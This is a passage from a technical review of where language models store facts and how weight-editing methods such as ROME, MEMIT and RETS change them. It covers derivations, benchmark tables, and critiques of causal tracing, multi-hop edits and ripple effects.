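| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| All six | 35.9% | 74.7% |

A Pythia model scored lower but showed a similar gap, with 10.5% after two-stage training and 48.9% after mixed training. Both Llama models could still complete at least 97% of the biographical facts, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. After two-stage training, accuracy fell steadily from the first attribute to the fifth, as expected if the model relied on the preceding sentences. Blood type is an exception, probably because it has few possible values and is easier to guess.

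Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict a person's job from the model's internal state as it read either biographies or questions. After two-stage training, a probe trained on questions did much worse on full biographies than on questions. After mixed training, the gap was much smaller. The gap also shrank to under 10 percentage points when they cut the biography to the one sentence about the job. The length of the preceding text therefore seems to cause more of the mismatch than the difference between a statement and a question does.

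They conclude that the model learns from mixed training to represent a subject and relation in the same way in both formats. This conclusion is about the combined query, not the name alone, so it doesn't show that mixed training favors enrichment. A consistent query would help a lookup at the final position just as much. They tried to exclude the answer from the probed state by leaving out the current layer's MLP, but earlier MLPs could already have added it.

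### Facts learned before and after pretraining

Weight grafting needs a version of the model that lacks the fact, so the two routes have been shown only for facts learned in fine-tuning so far. Models may store facts from pretraining differently. In pretraining, a fact may appear in many contexts, sometimes while the model is still learning to process names. When fine-tuning begins, the model can already recognize names and complete sentences, and it may store a new fact wherever a small change to those mechanisms is enough.

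Nief and colleagues also repeated the experiment with one-tenth the learning rate and added ordinary web text and film reviews to the training data. The overall pattern remained, but each route was less accurate on its own. Some of the redundancy in the main results may therefore come from training the model intensively on a narrow set of facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned their facts from scratch, which avoids this problem, but they were trained only on biographies and questions about them. A closer test would be to transplant weights between two checkpoints of a single pretraining run, one from before the model learned a fact and one from after. But the model would have learned much else in between, so the two sets of weights might no longer work together.

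## Where weight edits succeed, and what that shows about storage

Weight grafting shows where fine-tuning put a new fact. With locate-then-edit methods, researchers instead choose a site in the model, change its weights with a formula and check whether the model's answer changes. The best-known of these methods is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to test their interpretation of causal tracing.

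### How ROME changes a fact

ROME changes only the second matrix, $W$, of the MLP in one layer. This matrix turns neuron activations into the MLP's output. ROME treats $W$ as a memory in which each key is a full vector of neuron activations, not the pattern that a single neuron responds to.

To make a model complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Ford", ROME takes three steps:

1. It records the activations at the last-subject position, "Music", and averages them over 50 short random texts followed by the name. The average is the key $k_*$.
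2. It searches for a value $v_*$, an MLP output that makes the model predict "Ford" when placed at "Music". The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Beats Music is a", so that the model still treats Beats Music as the same kind of thing.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little effect on other keys as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles, and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has minimized the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$, which means that

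$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should minimize the same error under the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$, gives

$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, gives the update. The condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

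$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The keys from training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

A small example shows what $C$ does. Take an MLP with two neurons and two output numbers, the first for Apple and the second for Ford. The first neuron responds mainly to Beats Music. The second responds to companies in general, so it is active more often. Let

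$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, the output for Beats Music is $Wk_* = (2, 0)$, or Apple, so the required change is $(-2, 2)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 0.25)$ and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$, $\Lambda$ is $(-1.6, 1.6)$, and

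$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.4 \\ 1.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the edit, $\hat{W}k_* = (0, 2)$, which represents Ford. For another company with key $(0, 1)$, the output changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(-0.4, 0.4)$, a slight push toward Ford. If both neurons were active equally often in ordinary text, the push would be $(-1, 1)$. The formula thus concentrates the change on activations that are rare in ordinary text.

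### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested such edits on CounterFact, where each record replaces a true answer with a false one. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the new answer was more probable than the old one, first for the edited prompt and then for rewordings of it. The last column covers prompts about similar subjects, where the old answer should remain more probable because it is still true of them.

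| | Edited prompt | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

These were strong results for 2022, though the measure is lenient. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's average lead in probability was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but only 62.7 on other wordings. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports that ROME edits to GPT-2 XL carried over to 80% of other wordings in a test on 120 CounterFact edits.

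Some edits affected text well beyond the edited prompt. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with "a fellow physician" and inventing the first vaccine. Later layers can evidently use what ROME writes at the subject in contexts that were not used to compute the edit, as the enrichment account predicts.

Meng and colleagues also tried edits at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where they carried over to other wordings most reliably around the 18th of the 48 layers. Edits at earlier or later tokens either failed to carry over or affected other subjects too. Because causal tracing had identified the same region on average, they concluded that they had found where the model stores facts.

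### Spreading many edits over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J. It still worked well after 10 edits but was deteriorating by 32. The method they introduced, MEMIT, writes many facts at once.

For a single layer, let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts, and let $R$ hold the difference between the desired and the current output for each. MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over the old and new facts together, which leads to the update

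$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main difference: ROME forces the output to equal the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes the deviation from it along with the other errors. With the numbers from the example above, MEMIT's formula would move the output for Beats Music only five-ninths of the way to $v_*$, to about $(0.9, 1.1)$, so Ford would barely win. Scaling $C$ changes how much weight the old facts get.

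In GPT-J, MEMIT also spreads its edits across the MLPs in layers 3–8, which causal tracing had pointed to. For each fact, it first finds the change to the subject's vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply one-sixth of this change, layer 4 to supply one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each edit it recomputes the activations, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

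After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases of them. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures.

The 10,000 MEMIT edits were applied in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) instead applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another, and the score for similar subjects declined steadily, as it did with ROME.

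### Why a successful edit doesn't settle the dispute

If the model enriches the subject before it processes the relation, the early and middle MLPs at the subject are the natural place to edit. A new attribute written there should be available to any question that draws on the subject's vector. If retrieval instead depends on the query, an edit at the subject should fail to change the model's answer when a question makes it look up the fact elsewhere.

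ROME's success on other wordings fits the enrichment account. But the search for $v_*$ can end at any vector that makes the model output "Ford". The edit may write in an answer that attention then carries, even if attention normally carries only a label for the company. Or it may change the label itself, so that a later lookup treats Beats Music as a brand owned by Ford. In either case, the edit shows that a change at the subject can control the answer, but it doesn't show how the model found "Apple" before.

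Meng and colleagues also conjectured in the 2022 paper that the model could store any fact equally well in any of its middle MLP layers. If so, a successful edit in layer 18 is no evidence that the old fact was stored there.

### Tracing results do not predict where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing and editing fact by fact. They ran causal tracing on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers at a time. For many facts, the effect of restoration peaked outside layers 4–9, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then made ROME edits at nine different layers and measured how far each edit raised the new answer's probability toward 1.

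If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best at layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

They also used regression to find out how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

| Used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
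|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing result explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation. However, ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% explained by layer may reflect the contrast between the last layer and the others, which would leave little variation for tracing to explain.

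Their other experiments largely answer this objection. Hase and colleagues suspected that tracing might predict success better if the editing task resembled tracing more closely, so they tried four variants of the task:

- Changing the answer to whatever the model predicts when the subject is noisy.
- Erasing the fact by lowering the right answer's probability.
- Amplifying the fact by raising that probability further.
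- Forcing the model to give the right answer even when the subject is noisy, which is the closest match to causal tracing.

The experiments covered the original task and all four variants, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success. That left much of it unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relationship was in the fourth variant with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for edits scored on other wordings or similar subjects, and for localization by zeroing vectors instead of restoring them.

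Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so both results can be correct. Middle layers at the subject may be good places to edit nearly every fact because the name is complete there and many later layers can still use the change. The averages would then match even if the layer where each fact is stored made no difference to editing. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing that the last subject position is important.

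More recently, researchers have mostly chosen which layers to edit by how well the edits perform. In 2026, Park and Jo tried every block of four neighboring layers on 500 facts for each of their models, because earlier default layers did not transfer reliably. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that within a given model, the same layer is best for editing most facts, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

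*HiEdit* (2026) reports results that seem to conflict with this. It trains a selector to choose which layers to edit for each fact when a model receives many edits in sequence. In Llama-3-8B, the selector's choices beat random ones, especially at preserving unrelated answers and earlier edits. In a sample of 32 facts, the selector favored layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases. The conflict may not be real, since the best layer for one edit need not be the best for keeping thousands of edits from interfering with each other.

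### Overriding a fact without touching its store

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers write. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Suppose three layers each add 1 to Apple's score. If an edit makes one of them add −2 to Apple and 1 to Ford instead, Ford leads 1 to 0, even though the other two layers still raise Apple's score. Editing a fourth layer that had nothing to do with the fact, so that it adds −3 to Apple and 1 to Ford, gives the same result. ROME's search for $v_*$ can find either solution.

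*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible trace of this in GPT-J. After ROME edits, the old answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. But other wrong answers of the right type, such as another city, can also rank that high, so comparing the old answer with them would make the evidence stronger.

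*The Anatomy of an Edit* examines what changes inside a model after an edit. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt. For each method, the researchers analyzed about 50 successful and 50 failed edits, using Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score for components at the final position.

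The pattern was similar for all four methods. Attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLPs together reduced support for the old one. MLPs at the final position did little to promote the new answer in GPT-2 XL but gave it modest support in LLaMA2-7B.

For ROME, this fits the three-stage picture, since the edit changes an MLP at the subject and attention then brings the new answer to the final position. But in-context editing produced the same pattern without changing any weights, so the pattern shows how a new answer reaches the output, whatever its source. The evidence that the model suppresses the old answer is also weaker than it seems. Probabilities add up to one, so a component that only raises "Ford" also lowers the log-probability of "Apple".

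Cao and colleagues then changed answers by intervening on activations. They learned a map from the model's usual activations at the last token to the activations that go with the new answer, and applied it whenever a prompt resembled the edited one. The map changed all 120 answers when applied to the residual stream after attention in layers 31–47 of GPT-2 XL, and the change carried over to 92.5% of other wordings. It changed only about 2% of the answers when applied to MLP outputs in the same layers, which are well above ROME's edit site at the subject token. Because the intervention left every weight unchanged, it shows that a model's answer can change while the stored fact remains intact.

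### Effective edits at randomly chosen sites

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how well edits work at sites that no analysis has singled out. They studied truthfulness instead of individual facts, using Alpaca-7B and a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads.

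With this simple edit, the 16 selected heads worked far better than 16 random ones, apparently because the edit suited them better, so the difference may not show that truthfulness has a location in the model. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each site by training a small change to the weights that carry the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Edits at the selected heads and edits at random heads both worked about as well as training this change across all heads.

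Editing a single attention head worked as well as editing the full set for five of 24 heads chosen at random, and the probes had not rated any of those five highly. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit, by itself, provides little or no evidence that the edited site encodes the behavior.

Truthfulness is a general tendency, and it may be easier to control from many places than a single fact, such as who owns a company. ROME edits also did worse in Meng and colleagues' tests at token positions other than the subject's last token. But that comparison has the weakness Wang and Veitch identified, because ROME's formula may suit that position better than others. A fairer test would search for the best possible edit at every position and compare how well each one carries over to other wordings.

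### When the edited fact is the second step

A question that takes more than one step can reveal whether an edited model still retrieves the old answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, edited GPT-J with PMET, a method in the same family as ROME and MEMIT. In their example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited fact is the first step in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", which names Spain. It is the second step in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", where the model must first work out that Barcelona is in Spain.

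The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The unedited model's scores are for the original facts.

| | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, unedited model | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Questions, after editing | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| Sentences to complete, unedited model | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Sentences to complete, after editing | 43.4 | 4.6 |

The edited model often still gave the old answer. On a larger set of questions in which the edited fact came last in the chain, it did so 41.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 44.3% before the edit.

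In 2026, Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in LLaMA2-7B. ROME edits succeeded on 99% of the edited prompts, but the model answered only 20% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 4% when it came second. For MEMIT, the figures were 98%, 18% and 3%.

Such edits can fail because ROME and its relatives attach the new value to a key, the activations that "Spain" produces in early or middle layers. The word never appears in the Barcelona question, so no token produces that key at the edited layers. Using vocabulary projection, Zhang and colleagues found that information about Spain peaked at the final position in layers 15–17, and the answer followed in layers 21–24. When they changed the vector in layers 17–19 to lower Spain's score, the answer became less likely. Lowering an unrelated word's score had no significant effect.

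They conclude that deeper MLPs at the final position look up the capital, but their evidence that MLPs do this is weak. They lowered Spain's score in an MLP's output and then read the answer's probability from that same output. No part of the model runs between the two steps, so the test can show only that the output directions for Spain and Madrid overlap. An attention head could also turn Spain into Madrid, like the heads for capitals in Elhelo and Geva's experiments. Or the model may have learned a direct link from Barcelona to Madrid that skips Spain.

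Under any of these explanations, the model has a route to "Madrid" that the early edit does not change. Unless direct links like the Barcelona one explain most of the answers, this counts against the strong enrichment account, in which later components only select facts. It is weaker evidence about one-step questions, because the model may still rely on an enriched vector when the prompt names Spain and use the later route only when it has to infer the country.

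### Editing deeper layers as well

He and colleagues tested how the depth of a ROME edit affects GPT-J's accuracy on two-step questions. They also inserted the same fact into six layers at once, so that at least one copy would be in a suitable layer. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of two-step questions answered correctly. The last gives the percentage of CounterFact prompts about similar subjects for which the model still rated the true answer as more likely than the inserted one.

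| Layers edited | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

The best layer for a single edit depends on which step of a two-step question uses the fact. A fact used in the first step has to be available early so that later layers can build on it, while one used in the second step has to be available after the model has worked out the intermediate answer. Edits at later layers helped with the second step even though they worked less well on rephrased one-step questions, where accuracy fell from 80% at layer 5 to 28% at layer 20. He et al. attribute this decline partly to the keys. The similarity between a subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80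 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

When the edited fact is the second step, the right answer is the new attribute itself, so a model that gives this attribute too readily will get many questions right without reasoning through them. The drop to 17.0% for similar subjects suggests that this inflated the 39.8% score for six copies. When the edited fact was the first step, and the model had to go beyond the new attribute, six copies did slightly worse than one copy in layer 5.

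Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the parts of their method, IFMET, separately. IFMET first edits shallow MLPs with the usual one-step prompt, then edits deeper MLPs with a two-step prompt such as the Barcelona one. The table shows accuracy on multi-step questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PMET, shallow layers only | 15.9% |
| IFMET, both stages | 28.4% |
| Second stage with a one-step prompt | 17.7% |
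| Second stage in shallow layers | 15.1% |
| Second stage only | 23.1% |

The gain required both the deeper layers and the two-step prompt, so neither extra editing nor practice with longer questions explains it. The second stage alone gave 66.6% accuracy on one-step questions, compared with 99.6% for the full method, so the two stages seem to affect partly different routes to the same fact. But the second stage also finds a vector that produces the new answer, so it may override the old fact in the deeper layers, as ROME may at the subject.

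## What an edit to one fact does to the subject's other facts

ROME attaches a new answer to a key that it takes from the subject's name, so the edited MLP writes the new value whenever the model processes that name, whatever the question is. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit that made the German footballer Marco Reus a British citizen. The edited model also gave answers related to Britain for his wife and other relationships. In another example, ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, and the model then gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona.

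### One key for every question

ROME's formula shows why this happens. For any key $k$, the edit changes the MLP's output by

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the change that a given key receives. In the earlier example with Beats Music and Ford, the other company received one-fifth of the change. A key identical to $k_*$ receives all of it.

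When the name comes first, the causal mask makes the key at "Reus" the same in "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and "Marco Reus is married to". Both prompts therefore receive the same share of the change. That share is nearly all of it, because $k_*$ is an average of the keys for the same name in different contexts. The matrix $C$ can protect other subjects, but it can't distinguish between two prompts that produce the same key. Protecting the subject's other facts requires choosing a better value $v_*$ or editing somewhere else.

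The keys can differ when the relation comes first, as in "The wife of Marco Reus is", because the vector at "Reus" can then depend on "wife". This protects the subject's other facts from the edit only to the extent that the relation affects the key.

### Separating consequences from damage

Some of the subject's other facts should change. If Messi joins a new team, his league and country of residence may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for both wanted and unwanted changes. The table illustrates its six criteria with an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

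| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
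| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four criteria test whether an edit makes the changes it should, and the last two test whether it damages other facts. The line between the two isn't always clear. One of the rules that Cohen and colleagues use to generate questions derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, so an edit that gives someone a new sibling could also change their mother.

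The benchmark contains 2,000 edits based on facts recently added to the Wikidata database, 1,000 based on random facts and 1,000 about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues evaluated only successful edits, and only questions for which the unedited model could produce the facts needed. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared within 20 generated tokens.

The next table shows the average accuracy for GPT-2 XL. Of the three methods, only MEND trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes.

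| | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| Compositionality I | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Compositionality II | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Relation specificity | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

After a successful edit, the model thus lost most of its correct answers to unrelated questions about the subject. But accuracy on subject aliasing, which measures whether the new answer carries over to the subject's other names, was at least 86.8% in every setting.

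Cohen and colleagues also classified 200 of ROME's failures, across all the criteria, in each of three models. The model still gave its old answer in only 20.5–27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or avoided the question with text such as "unknown". So when an edit failed to produce a wanted consequence, it usually still had some effect.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than ROME. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, relation specificity for popular subjects was 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME. For random facts, it was 69.6% and 38.9%. The samples differ somewhat because each method was scored on its own successful edits. Still, the gap suggests that the model can combine one changed fact with the subject's other facts, and that much of the damage comes from how ROME inserts the change.

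### Why protecting other subjects is not enough

Later editing methods cause less damage, but not always less damage to the edited subject's other facts. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change so that it has little effect on keys from a sample of existing knowledge. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) builds on AlphaEdit by removing from the key whatever it shares with the keys of many other names, and by limiting the new value to two directions, intended to raise the new attribute and lower the old one.

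The paper tested three methods on 100 single edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits. It doesn't name the model for this test, but its main analyses used LLaMA3 (8B).

| | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |
| Logical generalization | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

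SUIT did worse than AlphaEdit on relation specificity, although it protected other subjects much better. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, in batches of 100, the model still answered correctly about similar subjects 74.2% of the time with SUIT and 31.0% with AlphaEdit. This makes sense, because a key that identifies Marco Reus more precisely still matches every question about him.

MEMIT's relation specificity score of 0.220 is harder to interpret because its aliasing and preservation scores are also very low, whereas Cohen and colleagues found high aliasing scores for it in GPT-2 XL. MEMIT's edits may have failed more generally in this test. If so, the low score would be weak evidence of interference between one subject's facts.

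### Two edits to the same subject

A shared key also means that a second edit to the same subject can undo the first. Suppose an editor uses ROME to change Reus's citizenship and then his club. If the keys are identical, the second edit replaces the first edit's value with a new one, and the search for that new value does not specifically preserve the new citizenship.

Making both edits at once doesn't remove the conflict. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the output changes that the two edits call for. With one key $k$ for both, MEMIT's formula for a single layer gives

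$$\Delta k = \frac{q}{1 + 2q}\,(r_1 + r_2), \qquad q = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$$

The fraction is always below one half. Each change therefore arrives at less than half its intended strength and mixed with the other.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, compared multiple edits to a single subject with the same number of edits to different subjects in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B. CounterFact has only 1.1 records per subject on average, so they built a benchmark called S²RKE, with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject.

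Of the six methods tested, ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and editing of knowledge neurons showed little difference. The small difference isn't necessarily a strength, because these three methods were generally less effective and their performance had less room to fall.

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues varied only whether the last edit in a sequence concerned the same subject as the first. The first edit scored much lower when the subjects matched, so later edits damage earlier ones about the same subject. They then made pairs of MEMIT edits to GPT-J and compared the keys. When both edits concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded less often than when the subjects differed.

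This is good evidence that a shared key contributes to the interference. But when two facts share a subject, their values also act at the same position and influence many of the same later components. Comparing pairs of facts about a single subject with different key similarities, for example by putting different relations before the name, would help separate the two effects.

An earlier test with MEMIT on GPT-J suggests that the problem is specific to the edited subject. Duan and colleagues kept the total number of edits constant and increased the number per subject from one to three. The edits succeeded less often and carried over less well to other wordings, but the increase did not affect answers about other subjects or general perplexity.

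MEMIT-Merge avoids conflicting targets by solving for all of a subject's new facts together. According to *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), this makes the edited facts sensitive to changes in the prompt's wording.

### Tracing the relation instead of the subject

Liu and colleagues argue that editors cause this damage because they ignore the relation. To study the relation's role, they reversed Meng and colleagues' causal tracing by adding noise to the relation words instead of the subject.

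Restoring sublayer outputs had the largest effect at the last relation token. Averaged over layers, restoring them there recovered 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. In Llama-2, the effect was also largest at the last relation token, but it was only 0.06 points. The MLPs with the strongest effects were in the early to middle-late layers.

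Processing at the subject may still be important despite this result. In a subject-first prompt, noise in later words cannot reach the subject, so the subject's vectors are already clean and restoring them has no effect. The last relation token is also the final position in these prompts, and restoring a late-layer vector there can recover the prediction no matter which words are noisy.

Liu and colleagues next adapted Geva and colleagues' attributes rate. They collected 200 possible attributes for each relation, such as languages for "is a native speaker of", and counted how many appeared among the 50 highest-ranked words at the last relation token. In GPT-2 XL, the rate rose until about layer 36 of 48. For one person's native language, the late-layer list included English, Arabic, Spanish and Hindi. Removing the MLP outputs at the last relation token lowered the rate much more than removing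 the attention outputs.

Across layers, the right answer's average rank rose with the attributes rate (rank correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J). They conclude that MLPs gather attributes that fit the relation and that the model extracts the answer from these attributes.

The first part agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that MLPs at the final position raise many answers of the right type. The evidence for extraction is weaker, because both measures would rise as the model approaches any sensible prediction. A list of languages also doesn't determine which one a particular person speaks, so the model still needs information about the subject.

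### Moving the edit to the relation

Based on this analysis, Liu and colleagues proposed RETS, which edits a middle-late MLP using the key at the last relation token. By then, the model has processed both the subject and the relation. For GPT-2 XL they used layer 36, well above the layer ROME usually edits.

An edit there could change the answer for every subject with the same relation. RETS therefore collects keys from 20,000 CounterFact prompts, puts them in a matrix $K_r$ and penalizes changes to the outputs for those keys. The update formula uses $C + K_rK_r^{\top}$ instead of $C$.

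The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL. The score for the subject's other facts is the share of questions on which the model's original answer remained more probable than the attribute the edit inserted.

| | ROME | RETS | RETS without the subject constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Other wordings | 96.4 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| Similar subjects | 76.0 | 68.6 | 35.1 |
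| The subject's other facts | 41.1 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| Fluency of generated text | 622.6 | 577.4 | 626.1 |

RETS raised the score for the subject's other facts by 37 percentage points over ROME in GPT-2 XL, 35 in GPT-J and about 30 in Llama-2, but its edits carried over less well to other wordings and did more damage to similar subjects. The constraint also lowered fluency, which measures how little the text repeats itself, but without it the score for similar subjects was only 35.1. The constraint's prompts come from the same collection as the test, so it may look better here than it would elsewhere.

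ROME's score of 41.1 means that on nearly 59% of questions about other relations, the inserted attribute became more probable than the model's original answer, even though it had been chosen for a different question. The measure also misses some damage. If the model now names Shanghai Shenhua as Messi's club, the edit still passes as long as "FC Barcelona" remains more probable than "Chinese".

The keys at the last relation token help explain the trade-off. Their average cosine similarity was 0.54 for different subjects with the same relation but only 0.39 for different wordings of the same fact, so an edit at this position affects similar subjects more easily than it carries over to paraphrases.

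These results match the first section's predictions for an edit fitted to one query. But they follow from where the key is measured, so RETS would have the same strengths and weaknesses even if the original fact were stored in the subject's vector. The results show that a model can use a new fact inserted at the final position, but they don't show that it normally retrieves facts there.

### Predicting ripples from gradients

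Instead of comparing keys, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict ripple effects from the weights that two facts depend on. Let $q_x$ and $a_x$ be the question and answer for the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ those for a related one. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta} P_{\theta}(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_{\theta} P_{\theta}(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

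Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ would raise an answer's probability most. A small step of size $\eta$ along the first gradient changes the second answer's probability by approximately $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients are similar, a step that raises one answer's probability should therefore raise the other's too. ROME and MEMIT make larger changes, in selected weights and toward a new answer, so experiments are needed to determine whether the score also works for them.

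Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with both editors. Its correlation with how well wanted consequences followed from an edit was as high as 0.85. The data formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the score predicts little within each one.

An edit to one fact can change a model's other answers in ways that don't follow logically. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar. When asked about his language, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of the expected "Arabic". The gradient for "Syria" as the answer was more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

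For relation specificity and preservation, however, they found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the right answer's probability. GradSim therefore helps predict which consequences of an edit will follow, but not which unrelated facts the edit will damage.

### Planning an edit together with its neighbors

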